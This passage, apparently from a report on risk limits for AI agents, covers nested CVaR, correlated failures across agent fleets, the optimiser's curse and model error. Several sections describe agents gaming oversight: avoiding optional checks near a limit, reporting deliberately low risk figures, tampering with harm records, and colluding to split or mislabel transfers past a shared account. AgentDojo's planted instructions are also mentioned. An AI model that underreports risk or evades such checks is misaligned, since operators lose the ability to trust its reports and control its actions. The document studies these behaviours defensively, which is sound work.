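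This consistency makes the agent more cautious. The repair plan's ordinary CVaR is $1,300, but its nested CVaR is $4,000 because the nested measure takes the worst 10% of the worst 10%. Over ten steps, the same calculation can depend on one run in 10 billion. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's example, the nested agent accepted a sure loss of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 5, even though the larger loss had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening after an unlucky first step.

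A nested CVaR is also hard to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017). A manager can understand "the average loss in the worst 1% of runs", but a nested CVaR has no such description. It isn't a reliable upper bound on the ordinary CVaR either, because *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) argues that applying a measure at each step can give a higher or lower figure than applying it once. Suppose a coin flip decides between a job that always loses $1,900 and a job with a 10% chance of losing $10,000. At α = 50%, the nested CVaR is $2,000, but the ordinary CVaR is $2,710.

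No choice of steps can reproduce CVaR exactly. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, only the expected loss and the worst case split into steps of the same kind. Entropic risk isn't coherent, so this result doesn't apply to it. It does split, because averaging exp(L/s) within each branch and then across the branches gives the same figure as averaging it all at once.

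A nested measure also does not guarantee that every optimal plan is sensible throughout. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) shows that some optimal plans under nested CVaR are still inconsistent, because the measure ignores part of the distribution. In the database example, the agent could waste $500 in every fault-free run and the nested CVaR would still be $2,000. Choosing the optimal plan with the lowest average loss would prevent this.

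A developer's assurance that an agent is "time-consistent" is useful only if the developer also states which risk measure the agent will apply at each later step. Shapiro and Li prove that, under mild conditions, one can construct later risk measures that make a given policy time-consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better.

### Rules for looking, testing and replanning

The simplest protection against deliberate ignorance is to make cheap checks compulsory, since an agent can't avoid a test that it has to take. For the storage agent, the company could add this to the violation clause:

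Before any irreversible deletion, the agent looks up who last used the folder, follows its links and searches for programs that refer to it, even if the estimated risk is already within the limit. It never deletes a folder whose risk, given everything it has learned, exceeds 1%, even if the yearly allowance would cover it. Each deletion reduces that allowance by the risk estimated after the checks, and when the agent replans, it stays within the remaining allowance. The risk of a plan takes into account the changes the agent would make along the way. Only a named person may change a limit in response to new information.

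Counting only the risk that remains after the checks gives the agent its own incentive to check. Deleting the archive untested uses up a 1% allowance. If a perfect test first shows that the archive is dead, deleting it uses none of the allowance, and the agent can use the 1% on another archive, which is worth an extra $5,000. This incentive disappears when the agent has more allowance than its work requires.

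A check that takes up someone's time should be worth more than that time. If the agent would otherwise delete a folder that nobody has opened for six months, asking the owner first is worth 0.01 × ($1,000 to rebuild − $20 saved) = $9.80, so the agent should ask if answering takes less than $9.80 of the owner's time. For a folder that nobody has opened for three years, asking is worth about one cent.

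The evidence for this kind of avoidance comes from mathematics and small planning problems, not from language-model agents at work. An operator can look for it in the agent's logs by comparing how often the agent makes optional checks on folders just below the limit and just above it. If the agent regularly inspects folders with a 1.1% risk but rarely inspects those with a 0.9% risk, it is probably avoiding information.

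## Failures that happen together

A company can perfectly enforce a risk limit on every agent and still suffer much more harm at once than it planned for. Each limit restricts how often one agent fails, but the number of agents that fail on the same day depends on what they have in common, which individual limits don't cover.

### One thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and every failure costs the same. The table compares three such fleets. In the first, the agents fail independently. In the second, a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a fault they all share, and the rest is independent. In the third, the shared fault is the only cause, so all the agents fail on one day in 1,000 and none fail on other days.

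| Fleet | Average failures per day | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of ten or more | Average in the worst 1% of days (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 63% | about 1 in 10 million | 4.4 |
| A tenth of the risk shared | 1 | 59% | 1 in 10,000 | 14 |
| All of the risk shared | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

A limit on average loss treats the three fleets as equal. A limit on the chance of any failure favours the third, although that fleet can lose all its agents in one day. At the 1% level, value at risk is four failures for the first fleet and zero for the third, so a limit on it also favours the third.

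In the second fleet, the failures of any two agents have a correlation of only 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. Even this weak correlation makes ten or more failures on one day roughly 1,000 times as likely as they would be if the agents failed independently.

### Adding up the worst cases

Over 100,000 days, each agent fails on about 100, so it averages 0.1 failures over its worst 1,000 days. Its CVaR at 1% is therefore 0.1, and the CVaRs of all 1,000 agents add up to 100, the figure for the third fleet. No form of dependence can push the fleet's CVaR higher, because CVaR is subadditive. Embrechts and Wang (2015), in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, include a proof that works by counting cases. Applied to the fleet, it goes as follows:

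1. Take 100,000 equally likely days and pick the 1,000 with the most failures. The fleet's CVaR is the average number of failures on those days.
2. That average is the sum of 1,000 separate averages, one for each agent, over the same 1,000 days.
3. An agent's average over any 1,000 days is at most its average over its own worst 1,000 days, which is 0.1.
4. The fleet's CVaR is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.1 = 100.

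The fleet reaches this maximum only if the agents' worst days coincide. The argument also works for losses of different sizes, though not for value at risk, which isn't subadditive.

Adding up the CVaRs is safe but can be restrictive. If the company wants a CVaR of at most ten failures, it can run 100 agents using the sum. If it knew that the agents failed independently, it could run about 3,800.

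### What agents have in common

AI agents can share several causes of failure:

- Weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model. If one copy of a model mistakes a folder of links for ordinary data, the other copies probably will too.
- Training data. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same mistakes.
- Instructions. If a company's guide calls a folder unused after six months, every agent that follows it may delete the folder for the yearly accounts.
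- Tools. A search program that overlooks a live folder overlooks it for every agent that relies on the program.
- Triggers. A price alert, or a malicious instruction on a web page, can reach the whole fleet at almost the same time.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The paper warns that agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe together.

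Sharing a model matters most when the agents face the same situation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors that small models made when estimating quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91 because the model tended to repeat its error on a given question. Repeated answers to any one question varied almost independently around the model's usual answer. A thousand copies of a model working on unrelated jobs may therefore fail almost independently until they all face the same question.

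### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. In the same estimation test, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. If n answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as

> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Thirty answers at a correlation of 0.59 are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of answers would be worth more than 1.7.

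In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they had different makers.

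Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Five small open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers, because judges that answer those questions correctly are all marked wrong. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of the questions, their measured errors would correlate at about 0.46.

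People seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of agents don't determine how often the whole group fails. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three will never fail together if the number of failures is always zero or two, but they will fail together a quarter of the time if the number is always one or three.

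Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in real data. All 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a program graded the answers, so a grading fault could also look like a joint failure. Joint failures also depended on the question format. Every model got the same ten of 79 science questions wrong when the models had to write their own answers, but no question defeated them all when they could choose from a list. An agent's work is closer to writing its own answers, because nobody gives it a short list of actions that includes a safe one.

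### Fifty purchasing agents

Agents can also cause harm together even when each acts sensibly. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 agents that each buy supplies for one product line. Each agent has a $50,000 limit per order and a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates total losses of up to $250,000 a day. It can recover 75% of an order's value on average, so a $20,000 order typically costs it $5,000. The simulated day has 1,000 steps, and during 50 of them a price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to place an order.

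Every order stayed within the individual agents' limits, but the fleet exceeded the company's $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the company's limit, but 200 agents reached 9.7 times the limit and 1,000 reached 48 times, because the fleet's total grew with the number of agents while each agent's limits stayed the same.

As a remedy, they tested a shared account kept by a program that the agents can't influence. Before each order, the program reserves 52% of the order's value, because 95% of orders lose no more than that. It refuses any order that would bring the reserved total above $250,000. With this account, the fleet stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. Losses ended at about 48% of the limit, since the average order loses 25% of its value and the program reserves 52%. When colluding agents divided a $1.5 million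 transfer into small pieces, the individual limits let all of it through, while the shared account let through $459,000.

Halting the fleet once its losses reached the limit worked less well. Final losses were 1.03 times the limit when the program detected them instantly, and 2.2 times the limit when it detected them 50 steps late. Stopping all copies of the storage agent from deleting after a first violation has the same weakness, because a shared trigger may lead every copy to delete its folders before anyone notices the first loss.

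### When the trigger also makes losses worse

A trigger can raise the cost of each order as well as the number of orders. For example, the price may collapse if many buyers try to resell the same goods at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore ran a version in which the alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Orders then lost 75% of their value on average, but the program still reserved only 52%. The fleet exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although its account showed no overrun.

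A full account of $250,000 represents about $481,000 of orders, and losing 75% of that would cost about $361,000. The other 41% of runs probably stayed within the limit because ordinary orders take up part of the account and lose less.

This failure doesn't contradict the proof that adding CVaRs is safe, because the proof requires each agent's CVaR to include the days on which the trigger occurs, and the 52% figure came from ordinary orders. The account also depends on each transaction's type being correct. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the fleet exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

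### Do real agents act together?

The purchasing agents were random draws in a simulation, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for agents. In the first, τ-bench, they compared repeated runs of 165 tasks. Which outside action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion, depended on the task far more than chance would explain. This is unsurprising, because agents given the same task should usually take the same action.

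The second benchmark, AgentDojo, is closer to a shared trigger. It plants malicious instructions in material that agents read while they work on different tasks. For 35 such instructions, each with at least 20 runs, agents took the same kind of outside action in an average of 84% of the runs with the same instruction, and the lowest share was 48%. However, there were only six kinds of action, and some agents may have sent or paid something because their ordinary task required it, so the 84% is not the share of agents that obeyed the malicious instruction.

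### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in lost work | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A shared account | 86% of orders during the alert, and later orders until the account resets | Charges are too low if the trigger makes losses worse |
| Worst-case addition | About half the orders that a full account would otherwise allow | Much of the limit goes unused on ordinary days |
| Charges that rise when actions cluster | None on ordinary days, and about half of the remaining orders during an alert | The increase may come too late |
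| Different models | Weaker results on some jobs, or several models doing each job | The models still share errors |

A larger shared account lets more orders through, but when the company doubled the account without changing its tolerance for loss, the fleet exceeded that tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Dividing the account works better. When one group of agents misbehaved, giving that group a smaller account within the main one raised the share of work that other groups could do from 48% to 89%. Letting someone approve up to 50 extra actions restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure that the company had chosen to accept.

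Worst-case addition for the purchasing agents means reserving the full value of every order. An order can't lose more than its value, so the total stays within the limit however the losses depend on each other. A $250,000 account then covers $250,000 of orders instead of $481,000. At the ordinary recovery rate, those orders lose about $62,500, a quarter of what the company tolerates. Reserving full value can reduce business by a similar proportion when some orders are refundable and others are final. In that test, agents carried out 1.8 times as much business when the account set a separate reserve rate for each type as when it reserved full value for every order.

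Raising charges only when actions cluster avoids this drawback on ordinary days. The program could reserve 52% of each order's value normally and all of it during an alert, when whatever was left in the account would cover about half as many orders. But the program has to notice the cluster almost at once. The fleet still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs with a delay of five steps, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never raising the charge. The account has room for only 14% of the alert's orders, and the agents place that many in roughly the first seven of the alert's 50 steps, so little is left to protect after ten. A company that knows which agents watch the same alert can avoid the delay by raising their charges as soon as the alert arrives.

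### What different models can add

Diversity limits how many agents one fault can affect. Suppose the company divides the third fleet of 1,000 agents evenly among ten models, and each model has its own independent 0.1% chance per day of a fault that disables all its agents. A typical accident then stops 100 agents instead of 1,000, but accidents are about ten times as frequent, so the CVaR at 1% stays at about 100. The average squared loss falls by about 90%, so a limit on that measure would reflect the improvement.

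Real models offer less protection than this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by patterns in the text they write, then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on other tests. Even the most different pairs shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though the excess over chance was about half that of the most similar pairs.

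Diversity can also mean relying on weaker models. Chen formed 455 groups of three models and took a majority vote in each. On hard questions, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on average. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, the group's effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, where the strong judges had a much smaller advantage, the mixed group did best.

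Changing the prompt is easier than changing the model, but it achieves little. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of five programs vote on each result. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for programs from one model. Using different prompts instead of the same one raised the figure only from 42% to 44%.

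Voting can still remove isolated failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had separately written the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. Coding agents wrote 48 working versions, which the researchers tested on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A single version averaged 387 failures and a vote among three averaged 131, but voting requires writing and running three programs.

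Most of that gain came from outvoting a single version that failed 10,469 times. About a third of the three-version groups still failed, on roughly 416 inputs each, mainly because programs from several companies' models made the same mistake. They calculated the circle through three points, when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Adding a test for that mistake to the acceptance check would probably have prevented more joint failures than adding more models.

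## When the probabilities are wrong

In practice, every risk limit applies to an estimate, because nobody can observe the true probability of a violation. Some estimates are too high and others too low. An agent that searches for the best plan within a limit tends to choose plans whose risk it has underestimated, because underestimating a plan's risk makes the plan more likely to pass.

### One hundred plans that should all fail

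Suppose an agent has 100 plans for moving a database. Each has a true violation probability of 2%, and the limit is 1%, so the agent should reject them all. It simulates each plan 300 times and accepts a plan if at most three runs end in a violation. Each plan averages six violations in 300 runs but has a 15% chance of three or fewer. About 15 plans therefore pass, with an average estimated risk of 0.8%.

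Each estimate in this example is right on average, and the bias comes entirely from the selection. Every plan that passes does so because its estimated risk is, by chance, at most half its true risk. The error grows if the agent then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Four times out of five, that plan had at most one violation, so its estimated risk is 0.33% or less.

This effect is the *optimiser's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value is on average worth less than its estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. In the simulations, the average shortfall shrank as the options' true values moved further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their results in 2007. The curse is therefore worst for an agent with many similar plans close to the limit.

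*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) describes the same effect for budgets. In the paper, a program chose among treatment strategies for simulated sepsis patients, with a budget for the total number of treatments. When the program simply compared each strategy's estimated average number of treatments with the budget, the true average exceeded the budget in 4.6% of its choices with seven candidates and 8.0% with 21. More candidates gave the program more chances to pick an underestimated one.

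### Correcting for the selection

One correction uses what the company knows about such plans in general. Smith and Winkler used this approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Suppose 90% of such plans have a risk of 2% and the other 10% have a risk of 0.5%. The company can then use Bayes' rule to combine these shares with the results of the 300 runs.

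| Violations in 300 runs | Raw estimate | Chance that the plan is a 0.5% plan | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 91% | 0.63% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 72% | 0.92% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 39% | 1.41% |
| 3 | 1% | 14% | 1.80% |

After the correction, only plans with at most one violation meet the 1% limit. About seven out of 100 plans pass, and one or two of those seven have a true risk of 2%. With the raw estimates, about 23 would pass, and 13 of those would have a true risk of 2%. The correction's accuracy depends on how well the company knows the usual risk of such plans.

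A simpler fix is to retest the chosen plan on new runs. In the first example, that plan would have only a 15% chance of passing again. But if the agent retests all 15 plans that passed, about two will probably pass again, so the selection effect partly returns.

The company can also make the first test stricter to account for the number of plans. To have 95% confidence in all 100 results together, it needs about 760 runs without a violation for each plan, instead of the 300 needed when testing only one plan. However, a good plan with a risk of 0.1% would fail this stricter test more than half the time.

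### When the model is wrong

Running more simulations reduces errors from too little data, but it can't correct a simulator that misrepresents the real system. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies when such a model ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. It proves that this is almost unavoidable if an agent can vary its policy continuously, for instance by changing how often it takes each action. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies score the same in the model or in reality.

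The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's score in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the model and reality rank all policies the same way. The result holds even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. It also covers risk, because a developer can give a violation a reward of −1, and a wrong model will then rate some riskier policy as safer.

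Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also bounds their size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, H is roughly the number of steps that matter, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε in total. Rearranging the paper's formula shows that the model and reality can't both prefer opposite policies by more than

> H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/ε).

With ε = 0.1% and 10 steps, this is about 0.09 out of a possible total of 10. With 100 steps, it is about 9 out of 100, so a reversal of that size could go unnoticed with the same model.

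Errors also build up in the violation probability, just as small risks per action do. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, the chance that a real run departs from the simulated one can reach 9.5%. A plan with no simulated risk could therefore have a real risk of 9.5%, well above a 1% limit.

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) tested two kinds of error in a simulated navigation task. The planner had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving the workspace. When it had exact distances to these boundaries but its model of movement had an 80% speed error, it planned routes that were safe according to the model, then broke the constraints in three of five runs. When it had a correct model of movement but noisy distances, it stayed safe but was too cautious to ever reach the goal. Five runs per condition are few,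 but they show that an error's effect depends on where it enters the calculation.

### How much error a limit can absorb

Kim and Jang measured how well a chance constraint tolerates cost estimates that are consistently too low. Their rule chose the strategy with the best outcome among those whose estimated chance of going over budget was at most 20%. They then lowered all the cost estimates and counted how often the chosen strategy's true average cost exceeded the budget.

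| Underestimate of costs | Choices with a true average cost above the budget |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

The rule that compared only the average cost with the budget failed in 28.9% to 88.7% of cases under the same kind of bias. The chance constraint did better because a strategy that rarely exceeds the budget usually has an average cost well below it, which leaves room for error.

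These figures don't show that the 20% limit itself held, because a strategy can have a 35% chance of going over budget and still have an average cost below the budget. In tests with random errors but no consistent bias, the true chance of an overrun exceeded the stated limit in up to 47.9% of individual choices, although the average across choices stayed within it. A small average bias doesn't make the rule safe either. The rule failed with one trained predictor even though that predictor's bias was within the range the rule had tolerated.

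The estimated spread of costs matters as well as the average. When Kim and Jang halved the estimated spread but kept every average correct, the rule accepted strategies it had previously rejected, and the true chance of an overrun rose to between 15.4% and 20.6%, depending on the environment. A company that checks only its agent's predictions of average cost would miss this error.

### An agent that reports its own risk

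A third kind of error arises when the estimator benefits from underestimating the risk. Suppose a storage agent reports the risk of each deletion, and a program blocks deletions once the reported risks add up to 1%. If training rewards the agent for the money it saves, it also rewards reports that are too low, because they get more deletions approved. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

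Suppose the agent reports a risk of 0.01% for each of 100 six-month folders, although the true risk is 1%. The reported risks add up to exactly 1%, so the program lets the agent delete them all, with a 63% chance of destroying live data. The company can detect the error by comparing the reported risks with what happened. If one of the 100 folders turns out to be live, the chance of that was at most 1% according to the agent's figures. But it may take months to notice the loss, and the comparison works only if the agent can't alter the record.

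*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an agent can tamper with the records from which a system learns about harm. As long as the records are accurate, the system can't distinguish "this causes harm" from "this causes a record of harm". If the agent finds an action that does damage and also stops it from being recorded, the action looks safe under the second hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering as harm and continuing to consider both hypotheses, so that a cautious system could avoid the first instance of tampering.

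The obvious precaution is to have a separate system estimate the risk. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that simulated evaluations are good evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it judges. A second copy of the agent's model would probably make the same mistakes. Even an independent estimator can become unreliable, because an agent that trains against it for long enough may learn which actions it rates as safer than they are.

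### When the analysis itself may be mistaken

A very low estimated probability can be smaller than the chance that the analysis behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

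> P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, that possibility adds 1 in a million to the total probability. This is 1,000 times the report's figure, so making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total.

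The same problem affects the company's rule for moving customer records, which caps the chance of losing more than $100 million at 1 in a million. Suppose an analysis estimates a plan's risk at 1 in 10 million. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000, or ten times the cap.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if all journals received the same scrutiny as the best ones. They distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of an error in the model. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, although the underlying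 theory was adequate.

An influential analysis put the risk that one particle collider would create dangerous "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, other researchers found a flaw in the safety argument, although their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. A physicist later put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no realistic level of confidence in an argument could support that number.

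One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. Ord and colleagues answer that when the estimated risk is tiny, almost any other value would be higher. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. That reply is less helpful for an agent that is about to take an action that could plausibly cause a disaster, such as changing who can read a customer database.

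Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than making the first more precise. If two analyses each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, and having one team look for danger while another makes an objective assessment. The company could compare its agent's predicted and actual rates of lost files before relying on the predicted rate of lost databases.

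### Safety margins and ambiguity sets

The simplest protection against a wrong estimate is a safety margin. In Kim and Jang's version, a strategy passes only if its estimated average cost plus κ standard deviations is within the budget. This rule led to no violations when costs were underestimated by up to 30%, but the strategies it selected had worse outcomes than those selected by the chance constraint. The main difficulty is choosing κ, because a margin of half a standard deviation, for example, doesn't correspond to any stated probability of an overrun.

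A *distributionally robust* chance constraint gives the margin such a meaning. It requires the limit to hold under every probability distribution in an *ambiguity set*, which contains all the distributions that the company considers possible:

> the highest value of P(L > d), over all distributions in the set, is at most δ.

In one simple set of possible distributions, the probability of exceeding any given loss may differ from the estimate by up to r. Kim and Jang show that guarding against every distribution in this set is equivalent to lowering the risk limit δ by r. If the limit is 1% and the estimate may be off by 0.4 percentage points, the agent can accept only plans with an estimated risk of at most 0.6%. If r is larger than the limit, the agent can't accept any plan. In a test with data from 349 people and 17 candidate strategies, the general formula for r gave about 10 percentage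 points at 95% confidence, so a stated limit of 20% guaranteed only that the true risk was at most about 30%.

Another common set contains every distribution with a given average μ and standard deviation σ. By Cantelli's inequality, which the Canary training method also uses, the robust constraint is

> μ + σ · √(1/δ − 1) ≤ d.

Suppose moving a database costs $20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the company allows a 1% chance of exceeding its budget. The multiplier on the standard deviation is √99, or about 9.95, so the budget has to be at least $119,500. If costs followed a normal distribution, $43,300 would be enough.

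The larger figure is exact, because one distribution in the set reaches it. In that distribution, the move costs about $119,500 with probability 1% and about $19,000 otherwise. The average is $20,000 and the standard deviation is $10,000, as required, and with any lower budget the 1% outcome would be an overrun. The company has to budget for this odd case even if it never occurs. It can lower the budget by ruling out such distributions, but then it relies on one more assumption.

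The constraint also assumes that μ and σ are correct. Suppose 2% of moves fail at great expense, and the company estimates both numbers from 100 test runs. There is a 13% chance that the runs will include no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be far too small, and a robust constraint based on it could allow a plan with twice the permitted risk.

### CVaR with a known error

With ε again for the most by which the model overstates the probability of staying below any given loss, and b for the largest possible loss, the full bound from Pariente and Indelman for ε below α is

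> true CVaR at α ≤ (ε/α) · b + (1 − ε/α) · (model's CVaR at level α − ε).

The bound assumes that all of the missing probability ε falls on the largest possible loss. That loss then makes up a share ε/α of the tail, and the worst cases in the model make up the rest.

Suppose the company uses α = 1%, caps the possible loss at $10 million, and has a model whose CVaR is about $200,000. With an error of 0.1 percentage points, the bound is 0.1 × $10 million + 0.9 × $200,000 = $1.18 million, well above a limit of $500,000. With an error of 0.02 points, the bound is about $396,000, and the plan passes. Once ε reaches α, the bound equals the cap b and no longer depends on the model's CVaR. If losses are not capped, there is no bound.

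Pariente and Indelman also calculate ε from the number of sampled runs. Their formula covers losses with any distribution, so it is very conservative when losses are rare. With the same $10 million cap and no losses in any run, the formula requires about 6 million runs to show at 95% confidence that the CVaR is at most $500,000. The rule of three requires only 6,000 because it uses the fact that no run had a loss. Both results apply only to the system that produced the runs, so a faulty simulator can pass either test.

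### A bound under the true but unknown hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that assigns a prior probability to each of several hypotheses about how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It gives most weight to the plausible hypotheses under which harm is more likely. This is meant to bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, even though the system doesn't know which one that is.

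Suppose nobody has opened an archive for three years. After looking at the logs, the system assigns a 90% probability to the hypothesis that the owners abandoned the archive, 9% to a yearly report using it, and 1% to a program reading it without leaving a trace. The chances that deletion causes harm under these hypotheses are 0.1%, 2% and 50%. The weighted average is 0.77%, which is within a 1% limit, but the true risk is 50% if the third hypothesis is correct.

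The cautious method ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps each hypothesis whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the level of a CVaR.) Its estimate is the highest harm probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least the true harm probability at every step.

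If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, α must be below 1.67% for a 95% guarantee and below 0.33% for a 99% guarantee.

| Method | Estimated risk of deletion | Decision under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.77% | Delete |
| Cautious bound, α = 1.6% | 2% | Don't delete |
| Cautious bound, α = 0.3% | 50% | Don't delete |

The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with a prior above zero. If every hypothesis leaves out linked folders, the bound doesn't protect them. A longer list makes such omissions less likely but makes the system more cautious. With a million equally likely hypotheses, a 95% guarantee requires α below 5 in 100 million, so the system has to consider extremely implausible dangers.

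A simpler version applies when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It uses the hypothesis for which the product of the hypothesis's own probability and its harm probability is highest, the third in the archive example. With enough data, that hypothesis's harm probability is at least the true one, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent's observations also depend on its own earlier actions, so they are rarely independent draws from a fixed distribution.

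Bengio and colleagues tested both versions in a small game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. When α was close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the results were similar to those of the weighted average.

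With a large α, the check still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. A check that overestimates risk in most cases can therefore still fail on the actions that matter most. Computing these bounds for a realistic set of hypotheses is also an unsolved problem, and approximating them with a neural network would bring back the errors that the bounds are meant to cover. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit the excess caution and how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator.
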